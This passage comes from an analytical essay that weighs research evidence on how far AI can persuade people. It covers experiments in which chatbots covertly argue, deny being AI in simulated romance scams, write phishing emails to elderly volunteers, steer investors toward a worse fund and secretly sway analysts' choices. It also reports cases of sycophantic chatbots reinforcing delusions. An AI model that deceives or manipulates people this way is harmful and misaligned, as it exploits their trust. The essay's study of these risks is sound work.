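Most of the AI's lead came from larger donations by those who gave. Only 6 more people in 100 gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. Giving 80 pence of an unexpected pound instead of 60 is a real change in behaviour and valuable to a charity, but it is far from giving up money one needs. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

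Hackenburg and colleagues' separate study of political actions, which had 14,779 participants including a control group, tested whether AI could persuade people to do several small things. AI conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. They raised donations by an amount equal to about 5 percent of a small bonus. Participants could also earn money for the cause by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. AI conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The tasks are measured in different units, but AI seems to have been least persuasive on the most tedious one.

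A swindler needs the victim to act, so the comparison with fraud depends heavily on whether changes of opinion predict changes of behaviour. The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people. Across them, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.18, compared with 0.05 in the first experiment. Both figures are imprecise. With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing also ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any link harder to find.

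Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get their signatures. Telling the AI to mix all the methods as it saw fit produced the most signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act came second, and leading them through a series of small commitments came third. So a system could get better at changing people's opinions without getting much better at getting them to do what it asks.

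### Suspicion, paid attention and low stakes

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr come closest to testing people who are on guard from the start of a conversation. Their 1,500 British participants all talked to the same chatbot. One group saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label made no difference, perhaps because about 98 percent of the people without one also realised that they were talking to a chatbot. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, half as far as those of people who got no warning.

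Suspicion therefore weakens persuasion, but a sizeable effect remains. This needn't be irrational, since someone who knows that a lawyer is arguing for one side can still learn from her and may sensibly change his mind. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Ratings of a policy can't show whether a warning would protect people much better against a request for money, where the stranger's motives matter more than his arguments, or would fail as it did with Jean Booth.

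People who learn a chatbot's instructions can also leave the conversation. Participants had to exchange two rounds of messages before they could continue with the survey, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would have left sooner. Those who had seen the instructions stayed slightly longer than the others. In *The Levers*, people could also stop after two turns, but they continued for seven on average. However, they had all signed up for paid research, and someone who ignores political messages at home may never reach the second turn.

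This places the participants between the public that a campaign tries to reach and the targets that a swindler keeps. They listen, as a swindler's targets do, but nobody has selected them for being likely to give in. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how a short conversation affects an ordinary person who listens. They can't show how many people would listen unasked, and they provide little evidence of what the same AI would achieve with the few who pass a swindler's screening.

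These experiments could overstate or understate how persuasive AI can be. People who revise an opinion by 13 points lose nothing if the AI has misled them, so they have little reason to resist, and the effect could be much smaller when the stakes are higher. But every persuader was also a stranger with only about 15 minutes to make a case. Donnie wrote to Booth for more than three weeks before asking her for money, and he probably would have got none if he had asked in the first 14 minutes.

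## AI persuasion in everyday use

People who open a chatbot at home usually want help with something, not an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far a chatbot could move political opinions under those conditions, over weeks instead of minutes.

Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used a chatbot without the hidden arguments. The third also used a chatbot without them, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

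Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, the first two figures would equal about 1 and 11 points, so the open conversation was about as persuasive as those in the survey experiments.

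The estimate of the covert effect is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would typically separate two of them by about 0.04 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The true effect could well be zero or twice the estimate, but it is almost certainly far smaller than that of the open conversation.

### Weak arguments or few chances to argue

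The covert effect could be this small because the chatbot argued often but persuaded hardly anyone, or because people seldom asked about the policy, so it rarely got to argue. If the hidden arguments worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who encountered them, an average effect of 0.034 would mean that only about one person in eleven raised the subject. If everyone raised it, the hidden arguments were about a tenth as strong as the open ones.

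The average could reflect weak arguments or a subject that hardly ever came up, and these explanations have very different implications for the ceiling on AI persuasion. Weak arguments would mean that covert persuasion is hard even with two months of contact. But if the subject hardly ever came up, the experiment mostly measured how often people talk to a chatbot about one economic policy, which presumably isn't often.

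Comparing only the people who mention the policy would separate the two. The slanted chatbot and the ordinary one behave alike until someone mentions the policy, so these people should be similar in both groups, and comparing them would give the effect of the arguments themselves. Kalla and Broockman similarly compared only voters who had come to the door.

Covert arguments could be weaker for other reasons too. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't argue its point for fifteen minutes. The covert arguments may also have faded, since one from the second week had more than a month to wear off, while the open conversation came at the end.

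Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a fair conclusion about chatbots that wait for users to raise a subject. But whoever controls a chatbot could have it raise the subject itself, or slant its answers on many subjects instead of one. Users might notice and leave, but the experiment didn't test whether they would.

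An effect of one percentage point isn't trivial. Campaign advertisements have about the same effect in survey experiments, and a company that already runs a popular assistant wouldn't have to buy airtime. If 50 million voters used the assistant, a true effect of that size would amount to half a million people.

An operator with something to sell doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up when users are already asking about the product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or an AI agent, and secretly promoted some of the titles. Everyone in such a study raises the relevant subject at once and can act on the advice immediately. A covert persuader with something to sell is therefore much better placed than one trying to promote a view on economic policy.

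### Texts that few voters answer

Political campaigns have to find people who will listen to them. In the November 2026 US midterms, some campaigns sent voters texts from AI agents that could hold a conversation. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. The share of voters who replied may be higher, because some voters presumably got more than one text.

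Figures from a single campaign don't have that problem. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 recipients, or 1.7 percent, had an exchange with the agent. The rest dropped out before any persuasion began.

If one in ten of Vector's conversations had won over a voter, which would be an excellent result for a campaign, the firm would have gained about 3,500 votes across all its races. The average effect per text would be 0.12 percentage points, which is too small for almost any field experiment to detect and close to Kalla and Broockman's average for campaign contact before AI.

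Even that may be generous, because the people who reply aren't a random sample. Some probably support the candidate already. Others reply to complain, and Parsi telephoned everyone who had expressed concern about the AI tool. The agents also have less information to use than the models in the experiments. Convos.ai, which supplies the technology, restricts its agent to material the campaign has uploaded, while those models could use any information available to them and sometimes made false claims.

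Vector trained its agent in deep canvassing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models told to imitate deep canvassing were less persuasive than models given no advice. But Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, says 10 to 20 percent of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. He described one woman who told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, then wrote that she had never shared this with anyone. Santalucia sells the product, and an hour of texting can include long gaps, but a few people do seem willing to confide in a campaign's chatbot.

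A reply rate of 1 or 2 percent severely limits a campaign, which needs more votes than its opponent, but it would suit a scammer very well. Four hundred people in conversation, some for an hour and a few confiding in a stranger, is roughly what workers in a scam compound hope to get from sending messages in bulk. The campaign software, Convos, also sorts people in a similar way, scoring each person from 0 to 100 on how warmly they feel about the candidate so that the campaign knows whom to pursue and whom to leave alone.

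Resentment may be one reason why so few people reply. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them, and found that they reacted more negatively to outreach meant to persuade them, and also to outreach by AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labelling a chatbot as AI did not change how much it persuaded people already talking to it. Both findings could be right if dislike of AI campaigning mostly affects whether people start a conversation.

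### What it costs to persuade one person

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of getting someone's attention and then changing their mind. Their survey experiment had found that a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and counted how many did.

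| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertisement on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid research participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbot would be seven to ten times as expensive.

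The low figure isn't absurd, given how little campaign advertising achieves in field experiments. But there is no good reason to expect a chatbot to be as persuasive outside the laboratory as inside it. Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than paid participants, or seemed less persuadable. The study also treated the cost of changing someone's opinion on a policy as the cost of winning a vote, though field experiments suggest that votes are much harder to win.

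The number of people who started a conversation is more reliable. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two. The dollar offer therefore drew about the same response as Vector's free texts. Under the study's assumptions, the chatbot's effect on each listener is a hundred times the video's, but its audience is less than a hundredth the size. The two methods therefore have almost the same effect per person who sees an advertisement, at 0.04 and 0.05 percentage points.

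In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that newer models had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements among people who took part. If a conversation became twice as persuasive, the cost per person persuaded would halve, but about 99 in 100 people would still scroll past without taking part.

### The missing effects of AI persuasion

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in studies hasn't carried over to real politics. He reasons that if AI persuades better than any human, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now.

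Tadepalli's most expensive example is AI advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project identified close to 300 of them in the midterms. Sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. One ad showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, and so did the Democrats nationally. Tadepalli adds that effective AI advertising should have produced a late swing to the Republicans, but polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

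This is weak evidence about persuasive skill. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a good advertisement moves opinion by only a point or so, which polling errors can easily hide. The advertisements were also a different test from the laboratory studies, because AI supplied fake pictures, some too absurd to believe, but didn't answer voters' objections.

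Foreign influence operations have had trouble reaching an audience. CNA reports that the analysis firm Graphika studied three groups of China-linked accounts on the social network X and found that most of the attention they got came from within their own circles. A Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts using over 1,000 automated accounts. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

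But these are only the operations that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that others may have gone unnoticed and that people who were targeted have a reason to keep quiet. Fraud records also leave out cases that nobody noticed or reported.

Tadepalli also cites the text messages, but he applies Santalucia's figure, that 10 to 20 percent stay for an hour, to the 1.7 percent who answered Parsi's campaign. Vector reported the first figure and Parsi's campaign reported the second, so they may describe different voters.

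He explains the gap by saying that experiments offer "easy-mode persuasion", in which participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and trust the AI by default. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still, so these bottlenecks will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

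Both are probably right about attention, at least where a stranger or a campaign initiates contact. The evidence from texts and advertisements supports this without relying on guesses about why an election turned out as it did. But Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect, and excludes deception, so his argument has little bearing on a persuader who gets attention by pretending to be a lover or a bank.

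The effects could also be missing because campaigns had barely started to use AI conversation in 2026. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics, told CBS News that they were "still very much in the experimental stage". Vector's 35,000 conversations couldn't have produced a visible national swing even if the agent had converted every person, so the absence of a swing doesn't show how persuasive the agents were.

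Measurement is also poor. Campaigns didn't publish randomised tests of their agents, and social media companies hold much of the data that outsiders would need. Covert experiments on the public raise ethical objections too. Researchers who secretly placed AI agents in Reddit discussions stopped after a public backlash, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed the agents' tactics in *How Far Did They Go?* Such a study can describe what the agents wrote, but it can't measure how much they persuaded people without a comparison group that never encountered them.

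Scarce attention may also limit AI persuasion in fewer cases than Simon and Tadepalli suggest. A campaign that texts strangers struggles to get attention, but the assistants people already use have plenty of it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. For such assistants, the eight-week experiment is a better guide than the texts, and its small average effect may be due more to the choice of subject than to a lack of attention.

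### Users who form delusions or attachments

A small average effect would also hide a chatbot's drastic effects on a few people. Reports of such cases have accumulated since 2025. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who came to believe things that weren't real, and explains that this can happen when a chatbot encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas.

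The best available estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress come from OpenAI, which can search their conversations. OpenAI published the estimates in October 2025, and Platformer calculated how many people they represented among the 800 million who were then using ChatGPT each week.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
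| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that OpenAI considers these figures rough and that the categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures are also based on signs in what people typed, so they would miss a seriously ill user who asks only for recipes and might include a novelist writing a paranoid character.

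OpenAI also estimates that 0.01 percent of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure quoted by Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. If the affected users write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages contains such signs, and the proportion is lower if they write more. Either way, most of what they type probably looks ordinary.

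Like the yearly fraud rates, the weekly rate for psychosis or mania could correspond to very different totals over a longer period. Over a year, 0.07 percent of users would be affected if the same people were affected every week, and about 3.6 percent if different people were affected each week. The true share is probably well below 3.6 percent, since these conditions tend to last longer than a week.

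ChatGPT has changed since OpenAI made these estimates. The company has retired GPT-4o, the model most often linked to serious harm, according to Digital Trends' summary of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, cut sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) by more than two-thirds. The research group Transluce found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. At the 2025 rates, about 630,000 of 900 million users would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, but the rates may well have fallen.

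### Whether the chatbot caused it

Some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* points out that symptoms of mental illness occur in every society, so some users of a large enough service will have them. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose 1 percent of adults had an episode of psychosis or mania each year, and each episode lasted four weeks. In any week, about 0.08 percent of adults would be in one. A chatbot whose users were typical of adults in general could then show a rate like OpenAI's without having caused any of the cases.

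The same rate could also include many cases that chatbots did cause. Not everyone having an episode will write to a chatbot about it, so people who were already ill could account for only part of the total. The rate alone can't show how many of the cases chatbots caused.

Stories of people who talked to a chatbot for weeks and then broke down don't settle whether the chatbot caused the breakdown. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, write a great deal and turn to a chatbot when other people tire of listening. The long conversations would then be an early symptom. The *Wall Street Journal* report cites at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to extended conversations with ChatGPT, and at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. As Digital Trends notes, these associations don't establish that the chatbot caused each incident.

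The chatbot could also have made an existing problem worse. According to The Decoder, experts warn that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thought, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems. Someone who briefly suspects that strangers are sending her signals might drop the idea if a friend laughed at it, but act on it if a chatbot agreed with her every night for a month. This seems the most likely explanation for many cases. If so, the chatbot would have caused harm, but only in people who were already susceptible.

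The change of models offers a way to test this. If the share of users with signs of psychosis fell soon after GPT-4o was removed, while the mix of users stayed much the same, the older model had probably been contributing. Tests of the models can't provide this evidence, because they measure how the chatbot behaves, not how many people become ill. For example, OpenAI reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model.

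Experiments on ordinary users are far too small to study the few who become unusually attached to a chatbot. If about 1,050 people used the slanted chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment, and 0.15 percent of them became unusually attached to it, that would be only one or two people.

These cases matter for the ceiling mainly because nobody intended them. No one at OpenAI meant to make a woman wait for an imaginary soulmate. A romance swindler spends weeks building attachment before he asks for money, yet more than a million people a week may have shown signs of attachment to a chatbot that wasn't designed to get anything from them. A system designed to exploit that attachment, and to target the most attached users, might get a lot from them.

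But these chatbots mostly reinforced what the user already believed. Agreeing with someone who thinks he has discovered a secret law of physics takes no skill in changing minds, because the idea was his. A swindler needs his victim to make a particular bank transfer, and a campaign needs a vote for a particular candidate. Chatbots that strengthen people's own delusions are evidence that some users will follow a machine into beliefs very far from reality, but much weaker evidence that it could steer them to a particular belief or action.

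## Experiments in which AI seeks trust and compliance

Researchers can't ethically persuade people to hand over their savings, so they usually test whether an AI can steer people towards a particular action by having it ask for something harmless, such as installing an app or clicking a link.

### A week with two new friends

The experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closest to a real romance fraud. The volunteers, most of them from a university community, signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was human and the other was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The volunteers didn't know that either partner was a machine, and the agent had instructions to deny being one.

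The AI and the human partner both followed a daily plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent of volunteers agreed to the AI's request, compared with 18 percent for the human's.

Only 22 people finished the study, so these percentages represent about ten people who agreed to the AI's request and four who agreed to the human's. The 95 percent intervals are roughly 27 to 65 percent for the AI and 7 to 39 percent for the humans. Because the same volunteers received both requests, the comparison depends on the people who agreed to only one. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If one of the four refused the AI, that figure rises to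 7 percent, above the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance. The paper calls the difference significant, but with so few people it is borderline at best.

Another ten people enrolled but withdrew for lack of time or interest. Counting them as failures, as a swindler would, lowers the rates to 31 percent for the AI and about 13 percent for the humans. The requests also differed, since the human partners always recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. Some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

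The evidence on trust is firmer. Volunteers gave the AI higher scores on a combination of standard questionnaires (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. They also sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive."

The human partners were people from the first author's university with six hours of training, not professional swindlers, and they did the chatting as part of their regular work. The agent could answer within minutes all day and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Its advantage may therefore have come partly from availability, much as the AI in the debating experiment benefited from typing faster than the champions. A scam compound can provide some of the same availability by having several workers share one persona.

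Some volunteers had doubts. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it. The paper attributes this to hindsight bias, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained clues, which the volunteers put together only when someone gave them a reason to. A clear warning at the start might have protected many of them, although Jean Booth had several warnings and kept paying.

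Installing an app is a realistic early step in an investment fraud, where the app would be the fake trading platform. But the volunteers didn't have to spend any money, and they had met their partners through a university study, which probably made the request seem safer. According to the paper, the 46 percent doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

### Clicks on AI-written phishing

A phishing message imitates a sender the recipient might trust, usually to get them to click on a link or reveal a password. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked on a link (95 percent interval about 6 to 18 percent). The click rate per email was 4.5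 percent.

The trial didn't include human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more persuasive. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that people fall for phishing roughly 9 to 20 percent of the time in controlled simulations, which puts the trial's 11 percent near the low end. Heiding and Lermen's volunteers may have been unusually careful, since they knew they were in a study about emails and got several odd ones within days.

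A click is also a much smaller concession than a payment. One successful email offered a free coffee. The link led straight to a page explaining the study, so nobody knows how many people would have entered a password or card number. But the few who click may overlap with the people real swindlers catch. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, and had avoided it only because his bank declined the transaction.

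More recent work does compare AI-written phishing with other phishing, but it measures people's opinions of the messages. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written emails tailored to a person's public social media posts less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails from an existing collection. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those rated more personal also tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49).

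This is weak evidence that AI writes better than a skilled human would, because the AI had personal information to work with and, if Herley is right, some senders of mass emails aren't trying to look credible. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which asked people to judge emails containing different amounts of information about their workplace, also warns that judgements in a study may not match how people treat emails in their own inboxes.

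### Advice to choose the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders more directly, in an investing experiment where participants had some money at stake. People recruited online set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3 percent of the final value.

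After fees, a payment of 100 units was worth (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units in fund A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 in fund B, before any change in the index. The index affected both funds equally, so fund B was certain to leave someone making payments of that size with more money. Fund A was certain to be better for anyone paying in 66 units or less at a time. Participants had already fixed the size of their payments when they saw the fees, so each of them had a right and a wrong choice.

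Without advice, 64 percent chose the better fund, not far above the 50 percent that guessing would produce. Other participants first exchanged up to ten messages with an adviser randomly assigned to promote one of the funds. The table shows the share who then chose the better fund.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 87% | 34% |
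| AI chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human layperson | 80% | 49% |

The chatbot ran on a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, which had identified the better fund 99 percent of the time when asked. Instructed to promote the worse fund, it misled many people who would have chosen correctly on their own. Human laypeople also misled some investors, but they were about half as effective, even though they could earn a £2.50 commission. In a smaller additional test, financial advisers came closer to the AI but were still less effective.

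Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest in their choice didn't detectably weaken the chatbot's influence. But the investors didn't learn which fund would earn the bank a bonus, so they couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, knowing which side the chatbot was on did weaken its influence.

Choosing the worse fund did lose investors money, but with average returns the loss was less than 9 pence, however much they had paid in. Few people would bother to check an adviser's arithmetic for so little, so the experiment provides little evidence about how they would treat advice on their retirement savings.

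### Professional analysts and a secret preference

In autumn 2026 Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published an experiment with 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Analysts might seem hard to steer because evaluating evidence is part of their job. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 of the 61 worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without an AI agent.

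The analysts had to advise an imaginary farmers' cooperative on whether to expand a programme that gave farms advice. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers had secretly assigned each agent a random option to favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and give way if the evidence went against it.

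On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when about 50 percent would be expected if the agent had no influence. They were about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86 minus 14). According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, agreement varied depending on the question, from 81 percent on which farms the evaluation should cover to 92 percent on how to measure productivity.

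Having an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. Analysts who had already expressed a preference switched in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with it and in 6 percent when the agent agreed.

Many analysts seem not to have noticed how much the agent influenced them. When explaining their choices, 77 percent reused its arguments at least once, but only 15 percent said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, about half (52 percent) thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, yet Obozrevatel reports that the agent had swayed them about as much as it swayed the others. Professionals made this mistake before language models too. The Transmitter describes a study in which a manipulated asking price affected experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students', though the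 estate agents mostly denied the influence and the students admitted it.

The analysts weren't foolish to follow the agent's advice. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, every option was defensible, and people can follow a sound argument without giving up their independence. The agent probably helped, too. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone, though the latter had less experience on average. When the options are about equally good, accepting a competent colleague's advice does little harm even if the advice is arbitrary.

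Analysts' final recommendations differed much less. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid reports p-values for this effect of 0.037 before adjusting for the analysts' characteristics and 0.069 afterwards. Both come from one-tailed tests, that is, tests for an effect in only one direction, and a conventional two-tailed test would roughly double them. The agent may therefore have had either a moderate influence or no influence on the final recommendation.

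By that stage the analysts could compare numerical results with a threshold, a productivity gain of 3 to 4 percent. The agent could still have affected the results through the earlier choices of method, but the analysts no longer depended so heavily on what it told them.

The researchers also gave the agents strong preferences so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary assistant with a slight leaning would probably have less influence, and the experiment covered only one task in one profession.

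### Vulnerable people or weak opinions

The results of the fund and analyst experiments can be compared by how much more often people chose an option when the adviser favoured it than when the adviser favoured the alternative.

| Choice | Adviser | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' choices of method | AI | 72 |
| The same choices, when the analyst had already expressed a preference | AI | 54 |
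| Analysts' final recommendation | AI | 18 |
| Online investors' choice of fund | AI | 53 |
| Online investors' choice of fund | Human layperson | 31 |

Nobody selected these people for being lonely, confused or credulous. An AI can therefore have very large effects on ordinary people and experts when they have little reason to prefer one option and lose almost nothing by agreeing.

The first three rows are the most informative because they come from the same group of analysts working with the same agents. The analysts were least susceptible on the questions where they had the most evidence of their own. Voters in Broockman and Kalla's study were likewise persuaded less about the candidate they knew better. The comparison between the analysts' choices is imperfect because the agent's influence on the final recommendation may have been mostly indirect, but differences in personality don't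 easily explain why the analysts' susceptibility varied.

People who don't know an answer may accept a wrong one from an AI. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Deliberately wrong AI suggestions made them much less willing to say so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

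How much trust an AI needs seems to depend on what it asks for. The investors had known their chatbot for a few minutes, and some knew that it served a bank with an interest in their choice. They needed only to think it understood fees better than they did. That kind of trust wouldn't have been enough for Donnie, who needed Booth to care about him. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* suggests that an AI can build personal trust too, but the partners recommended different apps, so the experiment can't show how much of the compliance came from that trust.

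Almost anyone would have a weak opinion on many of the questions that fraud victims get wrong. Few people know what a genuine cryptocurrency platform looks like or how a soldier abroad gets paid. Because a long fraud never openly asks someone to hand her savings to a stranger, ordinary people might follow a skilled AI further into such a fraud than the low rate of victims suggests.

The analysts' final recommendation is some evidence against this, because an agent that got its way on most of the small choices had much less influence on the decision they led to. But the agent argued honestly, and the numbers came from data it wasn't allowed to misrepresent. On a fake trading platform, the swindler would show numbers that supported his claims.

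Vulnerability may matter more when people stand to lose more by complying. A family that talks often or a cautious bank is little help against bad advice about a small investment, but may stop someone from moving her retirement savings. Testing this would require making the same request with different amounts at stake, to people who have someone to consult and people who don't. In the experiments with apps, links and funds, participants stood to lose almost nothing, so both groups might well say yes.

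## Arguments for extending strong effects to superhuman persuasion

Experiments can't measure the persuasiveness of AI systems that don't exist yet, so the case that future AI could strongly influence almost anyone depends on argument. Much of that argument appears on blogs, forums and podcasts, where "superpersuasion" can mean anything from very good salesmanship to mind control.

### From salesmanship to mind control

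One scale from these debates has roughly six levels.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| Below human | Explain a well-supported idea, but persuade less well than a friend or a good salesman |
| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as the best salesman at a local car dealership |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a cause they wouldn't have chosen |
| Tailored leader | Do the same with a great many people at once, using whatever works on each |
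| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands |
| Complete control | Make someone do anything their body is capable of |

The person who proposed the scale would be surprised if anything above the tailored leader were possible.

Today's AI doesn't fit neatly on one level of the scale. In typed conversations about policy, it is more persuasive than the best humans tested, a result that Clark (2026) calls decisive in *Import AI 462*. The lead disappears, though, when the AI has to write at human length and speed. AI also has no comparable record of getting people to devote their lives to a cause of its choosing. The scale leaves out how many people give in. Ordinary swindlers can get a woman to send her rent money to a man she has never met, which sounds like the hypnotic level, but they succeed with only a few people.

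The economist Bryan Caplan rejected the most extreme claims about AI persuasion in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He was confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. He is very probably right, but he picked an extremely hard case, in which a specific person is on his guard, the message is tiny, and the act goes against almost everything he wants. An AI that couldn't do this could still talk many people out of their savings over several months.

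At the other extreme, trevor1, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that some combination of 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30 percent of people that wild animal welfare is really important, and that a superintelligence could find it. This claim is about the share of people who could change an opinion, so it doesn't contradict Caplan's. But nobody knows whether such a message exists, and finding it would be hard. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10²¹⁵ strings of 50 words, nearly all of them gibberish. An AI couldn't test even the sensible ones on people one by one, so it would need a very accurate model of how people react.

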